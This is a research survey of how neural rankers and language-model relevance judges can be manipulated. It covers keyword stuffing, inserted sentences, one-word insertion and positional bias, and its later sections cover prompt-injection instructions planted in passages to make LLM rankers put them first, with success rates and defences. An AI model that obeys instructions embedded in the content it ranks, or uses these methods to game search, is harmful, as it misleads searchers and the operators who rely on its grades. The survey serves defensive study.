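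Tamber and Lin tested four rerankers and five retrievers, which are bi-encoders that search the whole collection. They also tested two relevance judges, language models that grade how well a passage answers a query on a scale from 0 to 3. They ranked each altered passage against the entire collection in the retriever tests and against BM25's top 100 in the reranker tests, then counted how often it came first and how often it reached the top five. For the judges, the equivalent counts are grades of 3 and grades of at least 2.

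The table gives both percentages for text added at the start of the passage.

| Model | Query once, unrelated passage | Query three times, unrelated passage | One unrelated sentence, relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (retriever) | 0.4 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 42.9 | 2.5 / 34.2 |
| BGE-large (retriever) | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 8.7 / 56.3 |
| E5, fine-tuned for search (retriever) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.4 / 46.8 | 9.9 / 66.4 |
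| E5, not fine-tuned (retriever) | 6.8 / 18.4 | 14.6 / 37.5 | 3.5 / 33.2 |
| Arctic-base (retriever) | 0.6 / 4.3 | 16.3 / 42.5 | 8.9 / 56.1 |
| MiniLM (reranker) | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 62.5 |
| monoT5-base (reranker) | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 0.4 / 57.3 |
| monoT5-large (reranker) | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 0.0 / 42.1 |
| RankT5-base (reranker) | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 7.2 / 74.4 |
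| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.2 / 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (judge) | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 22.6 / 59.5 |

### Unrelated passages that contain the query

When the query was added three times to a random passage, monoT5-base ranked the passage in the top five in 61% of attempts and first in 29%. These results are more serious for searchers than the average gains from prompt words because they concern the top of the list. Query words also help in the first stage of ranking. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), which examines search systems that supply documents to a language model, reports that an inserted query largely determined BM25's results, regardless of the accompanying text.

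One copy of the query was much less effective than three, especially on retrievers. Most of the gain came from the second copy. On MiniLM, the share of passages in the top five rose from 37% to 49% with the second copy and to 51% with the third. Inserting only the query's main words also worked less well than inserting the whole query. Three copies of those words put 43% of random passages in monoT5-base's top five.

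Meaningless text was often easier to promote than a real passage. When Tamber and Lin replaced the random passage with randomly chosen words and added the query three times, BGE-base ranked the resulting text in the top five in 75% of attempts, up from 43% with the random passage. They suggest that random words have no coherent subject to compete with the query words. MiniLM did not follow this pattern.

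The results also vary greatly with the kind of query. Tamber and Lin added one copy of the query to random passages in five more specialised collections and recorded how often the passage ranked first.

| Collection | Queries | monoT5-large | BGE-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | Web searches | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| TREC 2020 | Web searches | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| TREC-COVID | Questions about COVID-19 | 14.8% | 1.2% |
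| NFCorpus | Health and nutrition topics | 50.8% | 3.5% |
| FiQA | Questions about finance | 74.6% | 2.8% |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 85.2% | 18.1% |
| Climate-FEVER | Claims about climate change | 98.9% | 18.1% |

Tamber and Lin point out that the queries in SciFact and Climate-FEVER are statements. Inserting a claim makes the passage assert what the searcher wants to check, whereas inserting a question adds no answer. This can't be the only reason, because FiQA's queries are questions and monoT5-large still ranked the altered passage first in three-quarters of attempts. The number of good answers in the collection probably matters too, because the altered passage has to outrank them.

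Someone trying to promote a page would rarely start from a random one. In a more realistic test, Tamber and Lin added the query once to a passage that already ranked fifth. The passage rose to first place in 71% of attempts on monoT5-large and 55% on BGE-large. In a similar set of cases, GPT-4o raised the passage's grade from 2 to 3 in 46% and lowered it in about 6%. A passage ranked fifth is usually on the right subject, so a searcher who saw it at the top would have little reason to think it didn't belong there.

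### Relevant passages that contain an unrelated sentence

The judges showed the opposite pattern with sentence insertion. GPT-4o was almost unaffected by query insertion, but it gave a perfect grade to 53% of the relevant passages that opened with a random sentence and at least a 2 to 98% of them.

The higher percentage is not clear evidence of a mistake. The grading instructions assign a 2 to passages whose answer is somewhat unclear or surrounded by extraneous information, and a good passage with a stray sentence fits that description. The perfect grades of 3 are harder to justify, because the instructions reserve them for passages dedicated to the query.

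The rerankers' top-five figures need similar care. The model had originally ranked each passage first, and MS MARCO passages average 3.5 sentences, so most of the altered text still answered the query. First place is a stricter test. The unaltered original was still in the ranking, so the altered copy could come first only if the irrelevant sentence raised its score above the original's. With the sentence at the end of the passage, this happened in 17% of attempts on monoT5-base.

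Adding a second random sentence reduced the share of passages ranked in the top five by every retriever and reranker, for example from 57% to 35% on monoT5-base, but it did not reduce GPT-4o's grades. The content of the sentence had little effect on the rankers. Tamber and Lin inserted sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hateful statements, and compared them with random sentences of similar length. RankT5-base ranked 90% of the passages with hateful sentences in the top five, compared with 81% for the random ones. GPT-4o gave lower grades to passages with hateful sentences, with 41% getting perfect grades instead of 63%.

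Tamber and Lin also had GPT-4o write relevant passages and inserted random sentences into those. On monoT5-base, the share of altered passages ranked first rose from 0.4% to 33% with generated passages of about 50 words. They suggest this is because the generated text is more coherent, but part of the increase probably comes from the set-up. The clean version of a generated passage is not in the collection, so the altered copy no longer has to outrank its own original. The share ranked in the top five, which depends less on outranking that one passage, rose only from 57% to 70%.

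### Model size and training

Larger models were not reliably harder to manipulate. When one copy of the query was placed at the start of a random passage, monoT5-large ranked 4.5% of the passages first, compared with 7.6% for monoT5-base. With scrambled words, monoT5-large ranked 16.7% first and monoT5-base 10.5%. Three copies of the query affected BGE-large less than BGE-base, but BGE-large was much worse at rejecting unrelated sentences. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two judges, gave more than twice as many perfect grades as Llama-3.1 to passages with an inserted sentence.

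Training seems to change which manipulation works. The E5 retriever that had not been fine-tuned for search was more sensitive to a single copy of the query than the fine-tuned version, but only half as likely to keep a passage with an unrelated sentence in its top five. Tamber and Lin suspect that models learn to overlook irrelevant sentences from noisy training examples. Either version could therefore appear safer if only one manipulation were tested.

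### The effect of position

On most rankers, both manipulations work best when the text that matches the query comes first. Moving a single copy of the query from the start of a random passage to the end cut the share of these passages that monoT5-base ranked in the top five from 27% to 4%. Moving an unrelated sentence from the start of a relevant passage to the end raised the share for relevant passages from 57% to 97%. But an inserted query worked best in the middle of the passage on RankT5-base, and at the end on the E5 model without fine-tuning.

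*Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (2024), by Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly, proposes as an explanation that attention carries some of the relevance of a good sentence over to the text after it, an effect the paper calls "attention bleed-through". If so, an irrelevant sentence should do less harm after the best sentence than before it, even near the start of the text. Parry and colleagues found this pattern in all three neural rankers they tested.

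Their practical concern was advertising, so they took promotional sentences that Wikipedia editors had rejected, about products such as Honda motorcycles and Finlandia vodka, and inserted them into the top 100 passages for each of the 43 queries from 2019. They also had the language models Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 write advertisements for the same products using words from each passage. The table gives the mean rank change.

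| Ranker | Rejected sentence at the start | Rejected sentence at the end | GPT-3.5 sentence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −17.0 | −17.0 | −10.5 |
| ColBERT | −9.6 | −3.2 | −1.9 |
| monoT5 | −12.9 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| Contriever (bi-encoder) | −12.3 | −4.4 | −3.1 |

The advertisements lowered the average rank in every case, so this method hides unwanted text in a page but does not, on average, promote the page. On monoT5, the average drop was less than two places. Parry and colleagues' preference measure implies that, if ties were rare, monoT5 still scored about 37% of passages higher with GPT-3.5's advertisement than without it.

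Whether a reader would accept such a sentence depends on the subject. A motorcycle advertisement fits easily into a passage about the Isle of Man, but a generated sentence connecting vodka with vacuum-sealed cooking was absurd. The text generated for a passage on high blood pressure was fluent but potentially harmful, because it recommended vodka for relaxing.

Later work also points to a general bias toward early text. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) moved the answer sentence to different places in a document, and every bi-encoder tested scored the document highest when that sentence came first. A site owner who puts the answer at the top therefore benefits from the same bias without adding anything misleading.

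Parry and colleagues' promotion filter, their defence against such text, weights the ranker's score against the classifier's:

final score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × probability that the text is not promotional

A lower α gives the classifier more weight. For advertisements at the end of passages, the best setting raised nDCG@10 by about 0.1 on ColBERT and Contriever, as it did on monoT5. However, the best α was 0.1 for ColBERT and 0.4 for Contriever, so most of the weight went to a classifier that ignores the query. On monoT5, the same filter lowered MRR from 0.82 to 0.78, but the drop was not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues also chose α using the nDCG@10 results they report, so a search engine that had to choose α in advance would probably gain less.

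### Adding one word

A full query at the top of a passage is easy to see. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, asked how far a single word can move a passage. They chose a word close to the centre of the query's meaning, which they call the query center. To find it, they looked up a vector for each query word and averaged the vectors:

v(q) = (1/k) × [v(q₁) + v(q₂) + … + v(qₖ)]

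Here k is the number of query words. The query center is the vocabulary word whose vector is closest in direction to this average. For "remove candle wax", it might be "wax" or a related word that the searcher did not type. The vectors came from a set that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move opposites apart.

Karmakar and colleagues inserted the word at the start of the passage, substituted it for the most similar word already there, or used the ranker's parameters to find the best place for it. This last method calculates how sensitive the ranking is to each position, tries the word in the 20 most sensitive positions and keeps the version with the highest score. They compared all three methods with PRADA, an older method that replaces many words with synonyms, and reranked BM25's top 100 results each time. The table shows the mean rank change, with the success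 rate in brackets.

| Method | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5-base, 2019 | monoT5-base, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert at the start | +8.2 (57%) | +4.2 (44%) | +9.2 (57%) | +5.6 (50%) |
| Replace a similar word | +4.6 (38%) | +2.1 (31%) | +7.5 (54%) | +4.3 (46%) |
| Insert at the best place | +13.0 (91%) | +9.5 (87%) | +11.8 (65%) | +8.0 (59%) |
| PRADA | +17.8 (97%) | +20.1 (98%) | +11.6 (70%) | +7.4 (60%) |

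On monoT5-base, one well-placed word raised passages about as far as PRADA did, which changed almost 10% of the passages' words in the 2019 test. The 91% success rate was achieved only on BERT, with access to the model's parameters. Without that access, success rates ranged from 31% to 57%.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the word's meaning, because Karmakar and colleagues did not test an arbitrary word in the same places. Choosing the best of 20 positions would favour almost any word. In the nearest available comparison, Parry and colleagues found that unrelated text at the start of a passage lowered its rank on monoT5 by 9.1 places. That text was much longer than one word, but the finding suggests that the gain of 9.2 places doesn't come simply from adding something at the start.

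Passages ranked between about 40th and 80th were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that the best passages already have scores near the maximum, while the lowest-ranked ones are too far from the subject for one word to help. A passage that climbs 12 places from 60th is still far from the first page. The change matters mainly when a system passes only the top part of the list to a second ranker, because one word may then determine whether a passage reaches it.

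### When a repeated query word is honest evidence

A page of household tips may use "How do I remove candle wax from a tablecloth?" as a heading and answer it underneath. The heading is almost identical to an inserted query, but it tells the reader what the next paragraph covers. An expert writing about wax stains will also repeat "wax" many times without trying to influence a search engine. In both cases the words are good evidence of relevance, and only the rest of the passage distinguishes them from keyword stuffing.

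A standard principle of retrieval theory is that, other things being equal, a document that contains a query word more often should rank higher. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) used such principles to examine the same MiniLM reranker that Tamber and Lin tested, in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (later retitled *Pathway to Relevance*). They compared pairs such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end, and traced which parts of the model changed the score.

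Thirteen attention heads, small components that each compare words differently, did most of the matching. Their response rose sharply at the first occurrence of a query word and only slightly at later ones, which is consistent with the small gain Tamber and Lin got from a third copy of the query. When Lu and colleagues disabled these heads, the average score of passages with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. A simple formula based on the matching signals and word rarity also predicted the model's scores in 12 other collections, with a median correlation of 0.84. Word matching is therefore central to how this reranker judges relevance, so removing it would ruin ordinary results. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* found matching heads among the most important components of three cross-encoders.

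Retraining can make a ranker ignore some changes with little or no loss of accuracy. In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that replace words with synonyms. Ordinary training on attacked passages cut the attacks' success rate against a BERT reranker from 92% to 55%, but lowered the reranker's accuracy on unaltered passages (MRR@10) from 0.383 to 0.374. Their own method penalises the model whenever an attack changes the order of the results. One version reduced the success rate to 38% and raised MRR@10 to 0.391.

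Synonyms, however, are an easier case because replacing a word with a synonym should not change the meaning, so a ranker can safely learn to ignore every such replacement. An added query word may give the searcher new information. For example, if a passage explains how to get wax out of "fabric", a searcher can learn from the added word "tablecloth" that the method suits their problem. A ranker trained to ignore all added query words would lose that information. The retraining rule that Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin used avoids this because it penalises a stuffed passage only if it is non-relevant and outscores a relevant one. But the rule needs training examples in which someone has already established which passages are relevant.

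A separate filter leaves the ranker unchanged but can remove legitimate pages. Tamber and Lin trained a classifier on both manipulations, and it missed at most 2.2% of inserted queries in any collection. It also flagged 1.2% of the ordinary passages in MS MARCO, or about 106,000. A second classifier, trained with hateful sentences in place of random ones, wrongly flagged 12.6% of the passages in FiQA, where people write informally and sometimes coarsely. It also missed more than 10% of the inserted queries in SciFact and Climate-FEVER, even though it was trained on query insertion in the same way.

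GPT-4o's near-zero figures show that a model can correctly identify a passage full of query words as containing no answer, though studies using other passages and models have found judges easier to mislead. To reduce GPT-4o's weakness to inserted sentences, Tamber and Lin told it to give no perfect grades to passages with unrelated content and a 0 to those with irrelevant harmful content. On the 2019 queries, this cut perfect grades for passages with random sentences from 43% to 10%, but it also widened the average gap between GPT-4o's grades and those of human assessors from 0.56 to 0.64 on the four-grade scale.

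## Language models that grade relevance

GPT-4o almost never gave a good grade to an unrelated passage that contained the query, but other relevance judges do so more often. Grading errors can affect search results even if searchers never see the grades, because search companies use them to train and evaluate their rankers.

### How search systems use the grades

A relevance judge does almost the same job as a pointwise reranker, but returns a grade instead of a continuous score. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, see no fundamental difference between the two.

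In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had rerankers grade passages, taking monoT5's "true" or "false" as its verdict. They measured agreement with human assessors by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 2019 TREC queries, monoT5-base scored 0.39, while UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the judge used at Microsoft's Bing, scored 0.50. Rank1, a newer reranker that writes out its reasoning before answering, matched or beat UMBRELA on two of the five query sets.

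Companies and researchers use language models as judges because human grading is slow. Soboroff writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a typical TREC track needs about six contractors grading for two to four weeks. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) reports that Bing had used language models alongside expert human graders for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022. GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as ordinary crowd workers and predicted searchers' preferences more accurately. When Bing retrained parts of its ranker on the model's grades, relevance improved in one step by as much as it usually did in six months.

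Other companies have since used language models to grade relevance. At Apple, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Search Relevance*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on human grades and used it to grade millions of query-app pairs. Adding those grades to the training data of the App Store's ranker raised the share of searches that led to a download by 0.24%. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose grades are used to train both the first search and the ranker.

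Keyword injection could therefore influence a ranker indirectly. If a judge grades stuffed pages highly, a ranker trained on those grades may learn to favour such pages. None of the three companies' papers measures this effect, but the Bing paper warns that web authors might start to optimise their pages for language-model grades. Bing asks trained assessors to regrade a sample every week, and it runs separate systems against spam.

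A shared weakness can also hide the damage from the people who run the search engine. In the earlier example, where a stuffed page ranks first, above two relevant documents, correct grades give an nDCG@10 of 0.69. If the judge also graded the stuffed page as relevant, the same list would score a perfect 1.

Clarke and Dietz demonstrated a similar problem without adding words to documents. For TREC 2024, their team ordered a set of results by a language model's grades. The set ranked 5th when UMBRELA graded the results and 28th when people did. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team reranking its results with UMBRELA. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades.

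### Query words in nonsense passages

The main experiment on judges and keyword stuffing comes from Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They tested nine models, all of them now several generations old: Claude-3 Haiku and Opus, Command-R and R+, LLaMA3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models graded passages on the scale that TREC's assessors use:

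| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer |
| 2 | It contains some answer, which may be unclear or surrounded by other material |
| 1 | It seems related but does not answer the query |
| 0 | It has nothing to do with the query |

Each model graded relevance under three prompts. The basic prompt gives the scale and calls for a number. The rationale prompt calls for an explanation before the grade. The utility prompt instructs the model to consider what the searcher wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the page is.

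Alaofi and colleagues added query words to two kinds of passage. Random passages were 100 words drawn from a general collection of English text, so they made no sense. The researchers made one for each of 53 queries from 2021. Non-relevant passages were real text that search systems had returned for the query, but that both a human assessor and the model under test had graded as non-relevant. The researchers used 50 of these for each combination of model and prompt. They inserted either the whole query at a random place or each of its words separately at different places.

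With the basic prompt, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) gave a grade of 3 to about 26% of the random passages that contained the whole query. That is roughly 14 of 53 passages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. GPT-4 made fewer of these errors with the other two prompts, and also when the query words were scattered.

Adding query words to non-relevant passages made GPT-4 grade them above 0 more often, but under the basic prompt the grade usually rose only to 1. A search for the same query had returned these passages, so many were probably already close to the right subject. Giving such a passage a 1 is a much smaller mistake than giving nonsense a 3.

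To compare all nine models, Alaofi and colleagues used the mean absolute error, the average distance between the grade given and the correct grade. They took the correct grade to be 0 for every altered passage, so the error is simply the average grade:

MAE = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

An MAE of 0.78 could mean that 26% of passages received a 3 and the rest a 0, or that 78% received a 1 and the rest a 0. A search engine that treats only grades of 2 and 3 as relevant would be harmed in the first case and unaffected in the second. The published comparison also averages over the three prompts, so it can hide a prompt that works badly. Most models made noticeable errors, and all did worse on non-relevant passages than on random ones. GPT-4o was highly resistant to keyword injection, especially on random passages.

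### Passages that address the judge

In a separate test, Alaofi and colleagues began each passage with a sentence stating that the passage met the definition of the top grade. They classify this as instruction injection, though the sentence is a claim rather than an instruction. All the large models except Command-R+ graded every random passage 0 and made fairly small errors on the non-relevant passages.

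Adding a direct claim of relevance to a nonsense passage did not raise GPT-4's grade, but adding the query often earned the passage full marks. A developer who tested only the claim would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 was safe from injected text. One plausible reason for the difference is that a claim of relevance looks out of place in a passage, while query words also occur in most good answers.

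Judges that agreed more with human assessors on ordinary passages tended to make fewer errors, but agreement is not a reliable guide to resistance either. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between kappa and the average error was −0.68 for query words and −0.58 for the claim, so agreement accounts for less than half of the variation in error in the first test and about a third in the second.

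### How the judges compare with human assessors

The human grades in this study cover only unaltered passages. Assessors from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs TREC, had graded 33% of the 4,222 passages as relevant, meaning a 2 or a 3. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o graded 32% as relevant, GPT-4 graded 53%, and Command-R+ graded 84%.

The assessors agreed with GPT-4 92% of the time when it rejected a passage under this prompt, but only 56% of the time when it accepted one. The passages it wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues therefore suspected that query words were misleading the models, and tested this by inserting query words into passages.

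Alaofi and colleagues did not ask people to grade the altered passages, so their study doesn't measure how much better human assessors would have done. People would presumably reject a string of random words with a query in the middle. It is harder to predict how they would grade a real passage on a nearby subject, since earlier research cited in the study found that matching words influence human graders too.

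### Query words and instructions in eight languages

In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (July 2026), Vo, Sanderson and colleagues tested two newer models with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. They added either a query phrase or an instruction to passages from the 2022 TREC collection, in eight languages. The table gives the false-positive rate, which is how often the model rated a passage higher than the human assessors did.

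| Language of the added text | GPT-OSS, query phrase | GPT-OSS, instruction | Qwen3, query phrase | Qwen3, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| English | 27% | 69% | 38% | 54% |
| Arabic | 28% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Hebrew | 27% | 28% | 34% | 51% |
| Irish | 25% | 21% | 31% | 31% |
| Russian | 30% | 38% | 35% | 62% |
| Swahili | 26% | 18% | 30% | 35% |
| Thai | 30% | 22% | 35% | 43% |
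| Vietnamese | 31% | 28% | 36% | 54% |

Query phrases raised the rate by 3 to 9 percentage points on GPT-OSS and by 4 to 12 on Qwen3. Elsewhere in the paper, Vo and colleagues give the rates for unaltered passages as 19% and 23%, which would make each increase 3 points larger. On GPT-OSS, a phrase in Thai or Vietnamese had a slightly larger effect than one in English. A Thai phrase shares almost no words with an English query, so the models apparently responded to meaning rather than matching spelling.

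English instructions were far more effective than English query phrases on both models, the reverse of what Alaofi and colleagues found for GPT-4. However, the studies used different instructions. Vo and colleagues modelled theirs on a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, and these may well have been more forceful than a plain claim that the passage contains the answer. The language also mattered, so neither kind of text is reliably stronger, even for a single model. On GPT-OSS, Thai instructions had no effect, but Thai query phrases raised the false-positive rate by 8 points.

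Vo and colleagues also tried PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove injected text before grading. It reduced the false-positive rate for English instructions from 69% to 25% on GPT-OSS and from 54% to 30% on Qwen3. They report that the standard filter usually left query phrases in place because it did not classify them as an attack, and that a version modified to look for them removed nearly all. The false-positive rates for query phrases after filtering were 19% to 21% on GPT-OSS and 28% to 30% on Qwen3. These figures probably come from the modified version, because they are very close to the rates for unaltered passages.

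Rewording the query helped it get past the filter a little in English, raising the rate on Qwen3 from 29% to 32%, but made almost no difference in other languages. Irrelevant text written to resemble an ordinary passage did better, reaching 35% on Qwen3. The filter also sometimes deleted legitimate text. Vo and colleagues do not report results for unaltered passages after filtering, so the filter itself may have caused some of the remaining errors.

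### Why the studies disagree

Tamber and Lin reported almost no successful query insertions against GPT-4o or Llama-3.1, which seems to contradict the 26% for GPT-4. An experiment by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, helps to explain the difference. They took real passages that both people and four small models had graded as non-relevant, and added one sentence at the start of each. They then gave the same altered passages to all four models, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt.

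For the query "do goldfish grow", the added sentence was the query itself, a meaningless statement containing "goldfish" and "grow", or a real answer that avoided both words. Gemma-3-4B gave a 3 to most passages that opened with the bare query, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B mostly did not. When the sentence was a real answer, most of the models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3, so Gemma rated the question more highly than the answer. Yu and colleagues regard the low grades for real answers as a failure to recognise meaning when the words don't match. That is fair for the 1s, but a 2 is correct on this scale for an answer surrounded by other material.

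| Study | Judge | Prompt | Altered passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaofi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Basic | Random words, whole query at a random place | 26% graded 3 |
| Tamber and Lin | GPT-4o | Basic | Random words, whole query at the start | 0% graded 2 or 3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | UMBRELA | Real non-relevant text, whole query at the start | Most graded 3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | UMBRELA | Real non-relevant text, whole query at the start | Largely resistant |
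| Vo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | UMBRELA or a prompt based on separate criteria | Real text, English query phrase | False positives rose from 26% to 38% |

The choice of model explains most of the apparent contradiction. Alaofi and colleagues also found GPT-4o highly resistant, so the two studies agree about the one model they both tested, although they used versions released three months apart. Yu and colleagues' results confirm that models can differ greatly with the same prompt and passages. Gemma was also the most lenient of the four models when no words had been added, wrongly grading 38% of passages from 2019 as relevant, compared with 21% for Qwen. Part of its weakness to query words may therefore be a general tendency to grade too high.

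The prompt clearly matters for GPT-4, but it can't explain Tamber and Lin's low figures, because they used the same basic prompt that produced the 26%. Stricter wording might protect weaker judges. Under a grading prompt in Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, merely mentioning part of the query does not count as covering it, and extra material lowers a passage's grade. The first rule targets the kind of match that query words provide, but it would need testing on stuffed passages.

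The kind of passage has a smaller and less regular effect. Tamber and Lin used random passages on other subjects, which are easier to reject than text that a search engine has already returned for the query. But judges don't always reject nonsense. When Tamber and Lin put the query's main words at the end of a string of random words, Llama-3.1 gave a 2 or a 3 in 22% of attempts, compared with about 1% when the same words came at the start or in the middle. A test that used only one position could have missed this difference.

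The same behaviour can look like a serious weakness or none at all, depending on which grades count as a success. A judge that gives every stuffed passage a 1 has an MAE of 1, which looks poor, but its success rate by Tamber and Lin's measure is zero, because they counted only grades of 2 and above. This may explain some of the gap between studies on real passages. It doesn't affect GPT-4's 26%, since those passages received the highest grade.

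In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had Llama-3.1 grade unaltered Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100 but that people had judged non-relevant. The model wrongly judged about 70% of them relevant. Its estimated probability of relevance correlated only weakly with the articles' BM25 scores (0.26 for one set of queries and 0.28 for the other). Saha and colleagues conclude, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues, that query words do not strongly explain these errors.

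The two findings are compatible, because a model can make most of its everyday mistakes for reasons other than shared words and still raise a document's grade when someone inserts the query. Articles in the top 100 probably contain many of the query's words already, so there is less variation and a correlation is harder to detect. BM25 scores also depend on how many words a query has and how rare they are, so comparing scores across queries makes a correlation even harder to detect.

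## Instructions written to language models that rank results

A relevance judge grades one passage at a time, so an instruction injected into a passage can inflate only that passage's grade. Many newer rankers are general-purpose language models that compare several passages in a single input, so an instruction in one passage can also change how the model ranks the others.

### Candidates that share an input

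Language models compare candidates in three main ways. In pairwise ranking, the model receives the query and two passages and picks the more relevant one. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 decisions, which makes the method slow. In listwise ranking, the model receives a list of candidates and writes out a new order. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best passage from a small set, and a sorting algorithm repeats this with different sets until it finds the top results.

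With each method, the operator's instructions, the query and the candidates form one continuous text, and the model predicts its answer from all of it. In a decoder-only model, the design behind most chatbots, the representation of each word depends on all the text before it. Text in the first passage can therefore change how the model processes the second, and text in either can change the answer, which comes last. Labels such as "Passage A" show where a document begins, but nothing in the architecture prevents the model from treating a sentence inside the document as an instruction from the operator.

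Candidates can affect each other's scores even when nobody has injected anything. *Ranked by Position* (2026) examines rankers that score 25 candidates in one prompt, where changing only the order of the candidates can change the result. A model that assigns every candidate the same position number and restricts attention between candidates avoids this problem. Training an ordinary model to give consistent scores reduces it but doesn't remove it.

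### Two kinds of instruction

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, tested two kinds of instruction injection on such rankers. Both add a distinctive marker to a passage, followed by a few sentences addressed to the model. The "new task" version instructs the model to look for the marker instead of judging relevance. The "new criterion" version keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the marked passage counts as best. The new task version has to match the ranker's answer format, but the new criterion version can be used with any of the three methods.

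In many of the tests, the altered passage won more than 99% of the time with the largest models. But in a small trial on real web pages, the larger of two models moved the altered page less. In February 2026, a group at the University of Queensland re-examined these findings in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, using more models, more datasets and a complete search pipeline.

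In the basic test, the model first ranks unaltered passages that people have given different relevance grades. Pairwise ranking uses two passages, and the other methods use four. The researchers then add the instruction to a passage that did not come first, and the model ranks the same passages again. The attack success rate is the share of valid answers in which the altered passage comes first. Coming first is a stricter requirement than the improvement in rank that counted as success for monoT5, but it is much easier among two or four passages than among 1,000.

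The Queensland group ran up to 4,096 such cases for each combination of model, ranking method, instruction and dataset. The datasets were the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries and four specialised collections covering COVID-19 research, arguments, scientific claims and encyclopedia entries.

### Attack success by method and model

The table gives the attack success rate for the 2019 queries with the instruction at the end of the passage. It leaves out the new task version for listwise ranking. The Queensland group found an error in that version's prompt and, after correcting it, excluded the version from most later comparisons.

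| Model (parameters) | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criterion | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criterion | Listwise, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 100% | 75% | 76% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | 16% | 4% | 8% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
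| Gemma-3 (27B) | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (size undisclosed) | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | No valid answers |

Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, but the trend was much clearer for Gemma than for Qwen. The smallest Qwen model chose the passage with the new task in almost every pairwise test, more often than any larger Qwen model. The newest models in the table date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

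The web-page trial that contradicted the trend was too small to overturn it. For each of ten search queries, Qian and colleagues collected Google's top ten pages and added the new criterion to the page the model had ranked last. Across 11 wordings of the ranking prompt, the average shift ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 places on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and from 0.8 to 2.3 on the 70-billion-parameter version. These modest shifts suggest that near-certain success with short passages may not carry over to whole web pages. The Queensland results fit this, because success was highest in the collection with the shortest documents, which averaged about 50 words, and lower for arguments averaging 292 words.

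Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, is the clear exception. One part of the model processes the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Flan-T5 had low rates in pairwise and setwise ranking even though it ordered unaltered results about as well as much larger models, so an inability to rank doesn't explain them. Gemma-3 with 1 billion parameters also had low rates, but it ranked unaltered passages worse than BM25. In listwise ranking, Flan-T5 failed to write a usable list even without an injection, so its results there are not evidence of resistance.

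The instruction's position made little difference in most pairwise tests, but moving the new criterion from the end to the start cut its success rate on the largest Qwen model from 95% to 58%. In setwise ranking, putting the instruction at the end often raised its success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### Loss of ranking quality

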